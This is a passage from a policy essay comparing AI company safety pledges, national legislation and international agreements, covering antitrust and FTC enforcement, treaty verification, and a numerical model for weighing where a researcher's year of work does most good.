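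These survey experiments on pollution measured opinions, which may recover long before a legislature votes. For AI, the evidence is circumstantial. President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" when they signed the accord, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation in favour of self-policing. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, reported no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay on pacing. But no law on frontier AI has ever passed that quickly, and the White House opposed broad regulation well before the accord, which may only have given it a better excuse.

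The wording of a company pledge can reduce the danger that it weakens support for a law. A pledge that expires after 18 months, or that commits its signatories to support a law with the same content, keeps the campaign for the law going. Researchers should be most careful with a pledge that the whole industry signs and that asks for very little, the combination that weakened support most in the experiments.

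### When the law forbids the promise

Antitrust law may make some company commitments illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight expects this classification to determine whether any agreement to slow AI development is legal. A court could see such an agreement as a limit on output, and if it found no other purpose, it would be unlikely to accept safety as a justification.

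The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court ruled that an industry can't defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

AI companies were sued under antitrust law within a week of discussing a slowdown. Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied in agreement the same day. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies in federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* uses no leaked documents and treats the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. CBS News' *Lawsuit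 says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' argument that antitrust law doesn't allow "competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The plaintiffs don't say that the safety concerns are fake, but they want an injunction and three times any losses they prove.

Much of the case rests on a disagreement about whether the companies needed permission to cooperate. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei had written that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The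 complaint presents Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, a company that publicly asks whether safety cooperation is legal will give plaintiffs evidence to use against it.

The suit has weaknesses. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and several executives approving of the same essay may not amount to one. They also have to show how much a chatbot's slower improvement harmed its subscribers. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that, as of 3 October, no court had certified the class of subscribers they want to represent. But even a failed suit can lead company lawyers to cancel meetings.

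Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* and Holland & Knight's analysis suggest roughly where American antitrust enforcers draw the line on AI safety collaboration.

| What companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One company slows its own development | Very low, because it has agreed nothing with a rival |
| Several companies ask Congress for rules | Very low; the law protects joint lobbying |
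| Companies share technical details of threats, incidents and flaws in models | Low if they leave out prices, costs and business plans |
| Companies test models or do safety research together | Usually manageable if the cooperation is needed for the work |
| Companies adopt a common safety standard | Depends on whether it shuts out rivals or dictates product design |
| Companies agree on release dates, computing power or the pace of new capabilities | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |

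Few people outside the companies want a special exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Two longtime critics of large technology companies, his predecessor Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, think existing law is enough. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The companies may have asked for too much. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, far more than the waiver for certain conversations that Amodei described.

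Official guidance has more support than an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts mostly rejected an exemption, but many panelists wanted the agencies to say what they would allow. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. In 2014 the two agencies published a statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, and that statement would be easy to adapt to AI incidents. Guidance would not have prevented *Buist*, however, because an agency's promise not to sue does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

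Antitrust law mainly threatens promises that make sense only if rivals do the same. It has much less effect on measures that require no agreement between rivals, such as embedded evaluators or Anthropic's decision in November to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks. For measures that rivals must adopt together, a statute is more durable than a promise and also legally safer, because developers who obey a rule that applies to all of them haven't conspired with anyone.

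### When the law stands behind the promise

Existing law can also make a company's promise harder to break. The FTC Act forbids deceptive practices, and the FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. A company that advertises safety tests it never ran could meet that definition. The FTC has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A first case often ends in an order to change practices instead of a fine, but violating the order can be expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order.

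An administration that rejects new rules may still use existing law to enforce companies' promises. On 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, the FTC revealed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. AI Central reports that the investigation concerns what the companies disclosed about a series of incidents and how they contained their AI agents. The FTC plans to compel testimony from executives and from METR, which examined several of the incidents. Baker Botts adds that a White House task force, with Ferguson as a vice chair, is considering how liability law applies to AI companies.

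How easily a company's promise can be enforced depends heavily on its wording. An investigator can check the claim "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before release", but "We maintain robust controls" is probably too vague to be false. Promises about models that a company uses only internally are even harder to enforce, because customers don't buy those models. Enforcement may also lead companies to promise less, and to give evaluators less access if the evaluators' notes can become evidence. SB 53 deals with part of this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

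### What a treaty needs at home

A government can keep a promise to another government about what its companies will do only if it can make them comply. The United States helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention and ratified it in April 1997, but until October 1998 it had no law requiring private chemical plants to declare their activities and admit international inspectors. That law also allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. As a result, the United States could not fully comply with the treaty during its first years as a member.

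An American president who agreed with Xi Jinping to limit training runs would need powers to inspect private data centres, see training records and stop a run. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would provide a small part of these powers. Evaluators who already work inside the companies would also help, since they would know what a training record looks like and where people might hide something. This domestic work is useful even if no treaty is agreed, and Beijing would find a treaty hard to believe without it.

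### How rules travel

A regulation can affect companies abroad without a treaty. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020) the legal scholar Anu Bradford explains why companies around the world often follow European rules. The EU has a large market that companies don't want to lose, regulators who can enforce strict rules, and consumers who can't easily move elsewhere. Companies then apply the European rule everywhere if making separate versions of a product would cost more than it saved.

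For AI, the last condition matters most. A developer trains a frontier model once, at enormous cost, so a rule about how it trains the model or tests it before release applies in practice to customers everywhere. A label or an age check, however, is easy to add in one country and leave out in another. A researcher who wants a domestic rule to spread should therefore aim it at training and testing. Even then, the rule is unlikely to reach a Chinese developer that sells only in China, or a company that keeps a model to itself, because neither would lose foreign sales by ignoring it.

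### How rivals abroad block laws at home

The Trump administration wants American laboratories to stay ahead of China, and staying ahead is one of the most common arguments against domestic rules. The argument depends partly on whether Washington trusts China to hold back too. Suppose, with invented figures, that Washington values restraint by both countries at 4 units, an unrestrained race at 2, and restraint by American companies alone at 0. If *q* is the chance that China will also hold back, American restraint has an expected value of 4*q*, so Washington prefers it to a race only if *q* is above 50%.

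If the law lets the president lift the limits once there is good evidence that China is racing, the worst outcome is losing some months of the lead instead of all of it. That outcome might be worth 1.5 units. Restraint is then worth 4*q* + 1.5(1 − *q*), which is more than 2 whenever *q* is above 20%. A suspension clause in a domestic bill can therefore partly substitute for a treaty. The clause needs careful drafting, because companies that dislike the limits will always be able to find someone who says that China is cheating.

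The argument from rivalry with China is much weaker against rules that take little time to follow, such as incident reporting. Politicians who use it to oppose such rules may have other reasons, so answering it won't necessarily win them over.

### Amodei's order of steps

In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that laws should begin with transparency because disclosure would provide the evidence for better rules later. In 2023 and 2024, he says, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have regulated the wrong things. He thinks that evidence has now arrived and that binding tests should follow. Independent testers would check models above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model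 that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* also proposes an order in which the actors would move. Companies first admit embedded evaluators, which any of them can do alone. Companies in democracies then coordinate on common standards and limits, with help from their governments. In one version that Holland & Knight describes, a model that shows a dangerous capability must pass specified alignment checks before its developer goes further. The companies could also limit computing power, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, democracies negotiate with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express reports that Amodei would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release, and might later add a "speed limit" on AI that improves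 itself.

Putting evaluators first makes sense because limits that companies agree on before anyone can detect a breach are likely to fail. Requiring transparency before tests was also reasonable in 2023, but it is slow. California's first annual summaries of incidents are not due until January 2027, and Amodei himself says that policy is at least a year behind the technology.

The hardest part of the sequence to defend is leaving China until last, because by Amodei's own forecast an agreement would come several years too late. According to The Indian Express, he thinks widening the American lead over the next three to five years would create more room to negotiate limits. If serious talks began only after that and took four years, a reasonable central estimate, an agreement would take effect between 2033 and 2035. In his policy essay, he expects AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in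 a datacenter" if current trends continue for another year or two.

Critics also doubt that China would join a system designed to keep it behind. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* makes this complaint about Amodei's policy essay, in which an alliance of democracies would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, called the September plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Amodei's critics are partly answered by the fact that Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in September 2026 and kept talking after new American chip controls in November. This supports his view that pressure and narrow agreements can coexist, but it also means that global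 coordination began before the democracies had coordinated on much. Amodei says that the steps needn't come strictly in order, and they are better read as a list of which steps depend on others.

Amodei's view of the middle step has since moved towards law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require the evaluators his company had accepted voluntarily. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the proposal would also bar a company from using a much more capable new model to develop the next one for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei gives no values for the thresholds. He now says that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that refuses to take part could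 endanger the public. Moving to legislation also avoids the antitrust problem.

### The cartel objection

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would mainly benefit the companies proposing it. They lose money on a race that each is afraid to leave, so an agreed slowdown would let them spend less without being overtaken. Rules would also burden new competitors and the makers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The article's best comparison is with American railways, which lobbied for published freight rates because these stopped members of their cartels from secretly offering discounts. Embedded evaluators could do something similar, because any system that lets rivals confirm that nobody is cheating on a safety limit would also help them keep an agreement to limit competition.

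Trump's adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small developers can't. For example, if tests, evaluators and paperwork cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 4% for one that earns $500 million.

Amodei replies that the law would apply only to frontier companies. That would exempt most start-ups, but a company just above the threshold would still be at a disadvantage, and safety advocates worry about small models that people can download and strip of safeguards. Exempting those models makes a law harder to criticise as regulatory capture but leaves more of the risk in place. Open models can also be useful for defence. After Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, it analysed the attack with an open model because the safeguards on Anthropic's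 models interfered with the work.

It is more useful to judge safety rules by their design than by the motives of the companies that support them. Many safety rules suit the firms that already meet them, and a limit that saves a company money may still prevent a disaster. A regulator should set the limits instead of the companies, evaluators should report on safety without passing on rivals' plans, and costs should rise with a developer's size. Amodei's latest proposals meet some of these conditions, while the private agreement alleged in *Buist* would meet none. According to thezvi, Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have followed the rules, which seems an unlikely request from someone trying to form a cartel.

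### The links compared

The ratings below are judgements about how well the evidence supports each link for frontier AI in particular.

| Link | Direction | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks become statutory duties | Promises help law | SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws | Strong that it happens; unclear whether the laws would have passed anyway |
| Modest pledges reduce demand for rules | Promises block law | Experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz | Moderate for pollution, weak for AI |
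| The threat of a law produces better pledges | Law helps promises | Toxic releases studied by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett | Moderate for pollution, weak for AI |
| Antitrust law deters joint limits on development | Law blocks promises | The 1978 engineers' case; *Buist* is undecided | Strong for agreements on pace, weak for sharing safety information |
| Deception law punishes false safety claims | Law helps promises, but may make companies promise less | FTC privacy cases; its AI investigation | Moderate for specific claims, weak for vague ones |
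| Inspection powers at home make agreements credible | Law helps treaties | American delay over the Chemical Weapons Convention | Moderate |
| Large markets spread their rules abroad | Law does part of a treaty's work | European rules in other industries | Moderate for training and testing rules, none for models kept at home |
| Fear of foreign rivals stops domestic rules | Lack of a treaty blocks law | American officials' stated reasons | Moderate, since they may have other motives |
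| Embedded evaluators prepare for inspection | Promises help law and treaties | Two months of practice at two companies | Weak so far |

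## Comparing the options with numbers

A pledge that takes effect next month but changes little is hard to weigh against a treaty that would change a great deal but may never exist. One way to compare them is to estimate five quantities for each lever and multiply them:

value = *a* × *m* × *c* × *d* × *t*

- *a* is the chance that the lever is in force by the horizon.
- *m* is the chance that companies or governments then carry it out.
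- *c* is the share of the risk that comes from the developers and activities it covers.
- *d* is the proportion by which it reduces that risk.
- *t* is the share of the period's risk that still lies ahead when it takes effect.

The product is the share of risk over a three-year period that the researcher should expect the option to remove. All the inputs below are illustrative.

| Lever | *a* | *m* | *c* | *d* | *t* | Value |
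|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.8% |
| National law | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| International agreement | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8% |

Company commitments have a high *a* because companies sign them readily. Their *m* is close to 53%, the average score Wang and colleagues gave companies for keeping their 2023 promises. Their *d* is low because companies mostly promise what already suits them. An international agreement has nearly the opposite profile.

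The last input, *t*, depends on both when the lever takes effect and when the harm is likely. If the risk is spread evenly across the three years, a *t* of 0.9 means the lever takes effect after about four months, and 0.3 means after about 25 months. The risk from AI will probably rise over time, which helps the slower levers. If it grows in proportion to elapsed time, the same delays give a *t* of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.51. National law then comes first with 3.4%, ahead of company commitments with 3.1% and an international agreement with 1.4%.

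### Changing the horizon

In the next table, only *a* and *t* change with the horizon. The other three inputs multiply to 3.5% for company commitments, 9% for national law and 27% for an international agreement. Each option would remove that percentage if it were certain to be in force from the first day.

| Lever | 1 year: *a*, *t* | Value | 3 years: *a*, *t* | Value | 10 years: *a*, *t* | Value |
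|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | 0.8, 0.7 | 2.0% | 0.9, 0.9 | 2.8% | 0.9, 0.97 | 3.1% |
| National law | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.27% | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8, 0.8 | 5.8% |
| International agreement | 0.02, 0.2 | 0.11% | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.3, 0.6 | 4.9% |

Company commitments are worth about seven times as much as national law over one year, but only slightly more than half as much over ten years. Their value hardly grows after the first year because they are already in force and *d* stays at 0.1. The values in the table are shares of a different total for each horizon, so readers can compare options at the same horizon but not across horizons.

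Over ten years, an international agreement would rank above national law if its *a* were more than about 0.36 instead of 0.3. The Metaculus forecasts for a US–China treaty by 2035 fall on both sides of 36%, so someone with a long horizon has little basis for ranking either option above the other.

### The value of one more year of work

So far the figures describe each lever's total value, but the researcher's choice depends on marginal value. If a year of her work raises the chance of adoption by Δ*a*, the gain is

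Δ*a* × *m* × *c* × *d* × *t*.

Suppose that her year would raise *a* by 0.005 for company commitments, 0.010 for national law and 0.004 for an international agreement. An increase of 0.010 means a one in a hundred chance that the law passes because of her.

| Lever (3 years) | Total value | Increase in *a* | Gain from a year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | 2.8% | 0.005 | 0.016% |
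| National law | 2.3% | 0.010 | 0.045% |
| International agreement | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.032% |

Company commitments have the highest total value but now rank last, because they have a 90% chance of being in force anyway and getting one more signed reduces risk very little. International work ranks above national work if a year of it raises *a* by more than about 0.0056. Nobody can reliably tell an increase of 0.004 from one of 0.0056, so the choice between them is close to a tie.

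This calculation assumes that her work affects only adoption, but she could also work on what a commitment requires. Raising *d* for company commitments from 0.10 to 0.11 would be worth 0.28%, about six times the gain from a year of work on national law. Raising it to about 0.1016 would be enough to match that gain. A researcher who helps an embedded evaluator get access to training records may therefore do far more good than one who recruits another signatory.

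Because the five inputs are multiplied together, raising any one of them by 1% of its current value raises the total by 1%. It makes sense to look for an input that is low and that her work could plausibly raise, such as *d* for a company pledge. For a law that has already passed, *a* is 1, so all the remaining gains come from implementation, coverage and depth.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

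Grant-makers often split the value of an extra person or dollar into three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. *ITN framework* traces the approach to Holden Karnofsky's work around 2013 for what became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a quantitative version in 2014 for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Importance is the good done by solving 1% of a problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person or dollar increases those resources. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra person or dollar.

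Here the problem is getting a lever into force, so solving 1% of it means raising *a* by one percentage point. Suppose people already put 40 person-years of work a year into company commitments, 25 into national law and 10 into an international agreement.

| Lever (3 years) | Importance: risk removed per point of *a* | Tractability: points of *a* per 1% more work | Neglectedness: increase in work from one more year | Product |
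|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | 0.0315% | 0.2 | 2.5% | 0.016% |
| National law | 0.045% | 0.25 | 4% | 0.045% |
| International agreement | 0.081% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.032% |

Multiplying the factors gives the same gains as before. An international agreement is the most important and most neglected option, but it ranks second because a small increase in effort does little to bring about a treaty. Someone who considered only importance and neglectedness would have chosen it.

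People who use these terms loosely can count neglectedness twice. If tractability means how much one more year of work would achieve, the estimate already reflects how crowded the field is, and multiplying by neglectedness counts that again. *Evaluation Frameworks* describes the whole method as a proxy for the true marginal impact of a person's effort. A researcher needs the proxy only when she can't estimate that impact directly. It helps then because counting the people working on a treaty is easier than guessing what one more would achieve.

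Favoring a neglected field also means assuming that the first people in it do the most useful work. This is often wrong in politics, where the vote that completes a majority matters more than the first one. A field may be neglected because capable people tried it and gave up.

### How experts rank the options

Surveys of experts can check one person's estimates, but only if the experts have to choose between options. *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) found overwhelming support among 51 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society for many safety practices, including outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. This shows that the practices were respectable, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them, because the experts didn't have to choose.

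An earlier survey, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), came closer to the researcher's question. In October and November 2022, Max Räuker and Michael Aird of the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 229 people who knew the field how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals in AI governance, and 107 replied. The results come with a policy on how readers may share them. The team later added a comment that ChatGPT and other events had "majorly changed the landscape". The list of goals is still a useful reminder of options, but the answers are too old to guide a decision in December 2026.

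Two more recent panels seem to contradict each other. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds. The experts found incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards most promising. They found mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors least promising. They thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, and became more sceptical about feasibility over the rounds.

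*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European experts. Of those who answered, 80% disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation. The top-ranked way to keep European regulation up to date was to provide enough resources for enforcement, which 84% called important. While 86% thought global treaties or governing bodies for AI by 2030 were desirable, only 28% thought they were likely.

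Much of the disagreement comes from the panels answering different questions. The American panel considered whether measures were feasible as well as desirable, so a low *a* counted against mandatory rules. The European panel judged what the EU ought to rely on, and its doubts about self-regulation concern *m* and *d*. One European respondent complained that companies had promised early access for testing in Britain but hadn't provided it. The samples also differ, since very few of the European respondents worked in industry.

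Both panels are also somewhat dated. The Europeans answered in mid-2024 and the Americans in early 2025, before California passed SB 53. Illinois has since adopted mandatory audits, which the American panel considered one of the least promising measures. That is a reason not to dismiss strict state rules, though it is weak evidence about what Congress will do. Romanosky and colleagues expected progress to depend partly on states.

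*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, best matches the question of where additional resources would help most. It covers 59 people who attended a private meeting on existential risk, meaning risks of human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future, and agreed to share their answers. They could choose up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and China–US relations. Only 15% chose technical safety research.

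The results are decent evidence that this community wants more work on institutions, but they don't show which of the three options to choose, because all three are in the top group. A critic objected that the organisers had selected people with similar views and given them memos that argued for some of the priorities. An organiser replied that many respondents had already formed their opinions. The critic also suspected that some respondents had imagined a growing budget while others had imagined moving money between fields, and only the second forces a choice.

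*Expert Survey* (2025) ranked areas of research on AI reliability and security with its own formula, which multiplied importance by tractability for a maximum score of 25. Forecasting AI capabilities came first, and six of the top ten areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities. Eight areas were highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. The scores need careful interpretation, because an importance of 4 out of 5 doesn't mean twice the importance of 2. Multiplying probabilities avoids that problem, but the probabilities still have to be estimated.

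### Estimates for the separate inputs

Experts can help more by estimating one input at a time. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, multiplies a measure's chance of adoption by a score for how effectively governments implement it, much like *a* × *m*. A ban on AI-voiced robocalls gets 0.82 for adoption and 0.8 for implementation, or 0.66 overall. Audits for discrimination by AI get 0.28, and broad liability for AI only 0.04. In a test on 48 past cases, the method was wrong about 11, mainly surprising first adoptions and non-binding international declarations, so it is least reliable for the kind of understanding that Trump and Xi reached. Experts favoured five measures that were costly and attracted little public attention, and four of them failed. A researcher who favours such a measure should therefore probably lower her estimate of *a*.

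For government action, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows how *a* might grow with the horizon. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. These figures fit a constant monthly chance with a median wait of about four years, which gives 41% over three years. But restricting one release is easier than passing a law, and such a restriction may already have happened, since Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases.

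On implementation, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August. Most countries had relatively good institutions but were weaker on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Chinese companies and research bodies contributed heavily to the report, and it measures preparation rather than results. Still, it supports a lower *m* for an agreement that needs dozens of governments to inspect their own developers than for an agreement between two governments.

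Estimates of *d* are the hardest to find, and they vary with the harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts to estimate the annual chance, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

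That is a reduction of 68%, far above the 10% and 25% in the example. It assumes that both measures are in place and working, so it already includes *m* and *c*, and we can't tell from the experts' answer how much each measure contributes. The screening law doesn't regulate AI developers, which suggests that someone worried about biological attacks should add it to her list of national levers. But most of the experts were wrong about when AI would match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. They expected it to happen after 2030, and OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

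MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* covered a broader set of harms, asking 272 experts about 24 risks. They put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% if nothing changed, and about 12% if companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. By their estimates, all such efforts together would cut the risk by about 44%. A researcher who expects one ordinary national law to cut it by more should have a good explanation. The study didn't ask the experts to rank interventions, and they may have had quite different measures in mind.

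### False precision

A value of 2.8% looks more exact than the guesses behind it. If each of the five inputs has a typical error of a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the typical error of the product is a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. The error is somewhat smaller for company commitments, because an *a* of 0.9 can't double. But the gap between 2.8% and 2.3% is still meaningless, and the gap between 2.8% and 0.8% isn't large compared with the error.

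Judgement alone, which critics of such calculations sometimes prefer, has to rely on the same five quantities, and leaving them unstated makes it harder for a colleague to say which one is wrong. The most useful results are the points at which the ranking changes, such as the 0.0056 at which international work overtakes national work. Two people who disagree about the total may still agree that a year of treaty work falls below that threshold. If she can't defend even a range for an input, she needs methods for choosing without probabilities.

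### Inputs that move together

Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when the inputs depend on each other. Suppose two political climates are equally likely. In the good one, a law has an 80% chance of passing and reduces the risk it covers by 40%. In the bad one, the figures are 20% and 10%. The average *a* is 0.5 and the average *d* is 0.25, as in the example, and their product is 0.125. But the true average of *a* × *d* is (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1)/2, or 0.17. Using that figure raises the law's value over three years from 2.3% to 3.1%, which puts the law ahead of company commitments.

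The opposite happens if strong bills are harder to pass. If a bill that reduces risk by 10% has an 80% chance of passing and one that reduces it by 40% has a 20% chance, the average of *a* × *d* is only 0.08, and the law's value falls to 1.4%. The experience of American states suggests that this pattern is common. Estimating each version of a bill separately is safer than using averages for an imaginary typical bill.

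The chance of adoption, *a*, and the risk still ahead, *t*, can also be linked. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal surveyed foreign policy experts for the Council on Foreign Relations between April and June 2026 and received 362 responses. More than 70% thought that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. An accident would therefore raise *a* for an agreement, but it would also lower *t*, because some of the harm the agreement was meant to prevent would already have happened.

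### Levers that affect each other

A year of work on one option can change another's chance of adoption, as the evidence on pledges and laws suggests. In the three-year example, each percentage point of *a* for national law is worth 0.045%. If a year spent on company commitments also raises the law's chance by one point, the gain from that year rises from 0.016% to 0.061%, the highest of the three. If it lowers the law's chance by one point, it causes a net loss of 0.029%. The work becomes harmful overall once it lowers the law's chance by more than about a third of a percentage point.

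Some forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected governments to act late because voluntary restraint by companies would take the place of regulation.

### Rules that do harm

All five inputs are positive, so the formula can't describe a rule that makes things worse. For example, a law may divert safety staff into useless paperwork or hold back careful developers while others catch up. In Brandt and Segal's survey, 43% thought a binding treaty would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. That would make compliance easier to check, but would be dangerous if those few abused their power. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* reports a 2023 discussion of whether limits on computing power might intensify competition between developers. The participants thought the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh the harm from any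 added competition.

To include such effects, let *h* be the risk that a lever adds if it comes into force, as a share of the period's risk. The net value is then

*a* × (*m* × *c* × *d* × *t* − *h*).

With illustrative values for *h*, the marginal ranking over three years changes.

| Lever | Risk removed if in force | Risk added (*h*) | Net effect if in force | Gain from a year's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
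| Company commitments | 3.15% | 0.5% | 2.65% | 0.013% |
| National law | 4.5% | 2% | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| International agreement | 8.1% | 1% | 7.1% | 0.028% |

International work now comes first, and the totals become 2.4% for company commitments, 1.3% for national law and 0.7% for an agreement. If *h* for the law were above 4.5%, passing it would do more harm than good, so a more effective campaigner would do more damage. It is therefore worth delaying a campaign for a while to study *h*, especially if the rule would be hard to repeal.

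Officials deciding whether to adopt a rule consider its ordinary costs as well as its effect on safety. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) proposes combining people's evaluations of a policy, experts' estimates of what it would cost to implement and a language model's assessment of how far it would reduce perceived harm. The first two could improve an estimate of *a*, but the model's assessment is much weaker evidence for *d*.

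A failed attempt at an international agreement can do harm, just as a failed campaign for a moratorium can. In the three-year example, without *h*, a failure that added 0.9% to the risk would cancel the expected benefit of the attempt. If negotiations would begin only because of the researcher, she has to count that harm against her own work, but if they are already under way, helping them succeed also makes the harm less likely.

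## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Some of the inputs for comparing levers are so uncertain that a researcher can't defend even a range. This is deep uncertainty, where informed people can't agree on the probabilities or on the model that should produce them. Forecasts of advanced AI are an example. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys a year apart. The wording of the question can shift the answer by another 10 to 15 years. Even people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often disagree widely.

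### Three uncertainties

Someone who doubts that a law will help may be unsure whether legislators will adopt it, whether officials and companies will carry it out, or whether it would reduce the risk even if they did.

Adoption is the hardest of these to predict, because it depends on elections, leaders and accidents. A researcher who counts votes, asks committee staff what they would accept and reads forecasting sites may learn that a bill has little chance in the current session, but not whether a crisis will change that. Forecasters also disagree widely about a US–China treaty, and more reading is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

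Research helps most with questions about implementation, because implementation leaves records. Wang and colleagues used only published evidence to score 16 companies on their 2023 promises. Before a bill passes, a researcher can find out how many people work in the office that would enforce it. Newer measures have few records, though SB 53's first annual summaries should soon add some.

Experiments can partly show whether a measure works in practice. For example, a company can plant a known flaw in a model and see whether auditors find it. But no experiment can show how much audits reduce the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five American proposals from a company, advocacy groups, academics, a state legislature and members of Congress. Most of the proposals relied on skilled staff and sound procedures,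 but they differed on which techniques reduce the risks best.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making (RDM), which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, starts from a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails, whereas analysts usually settle on a forecast and then look for the best plan for it. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed using computers to examine a vast range of plausible futures and to design near-term steps that work well across them.

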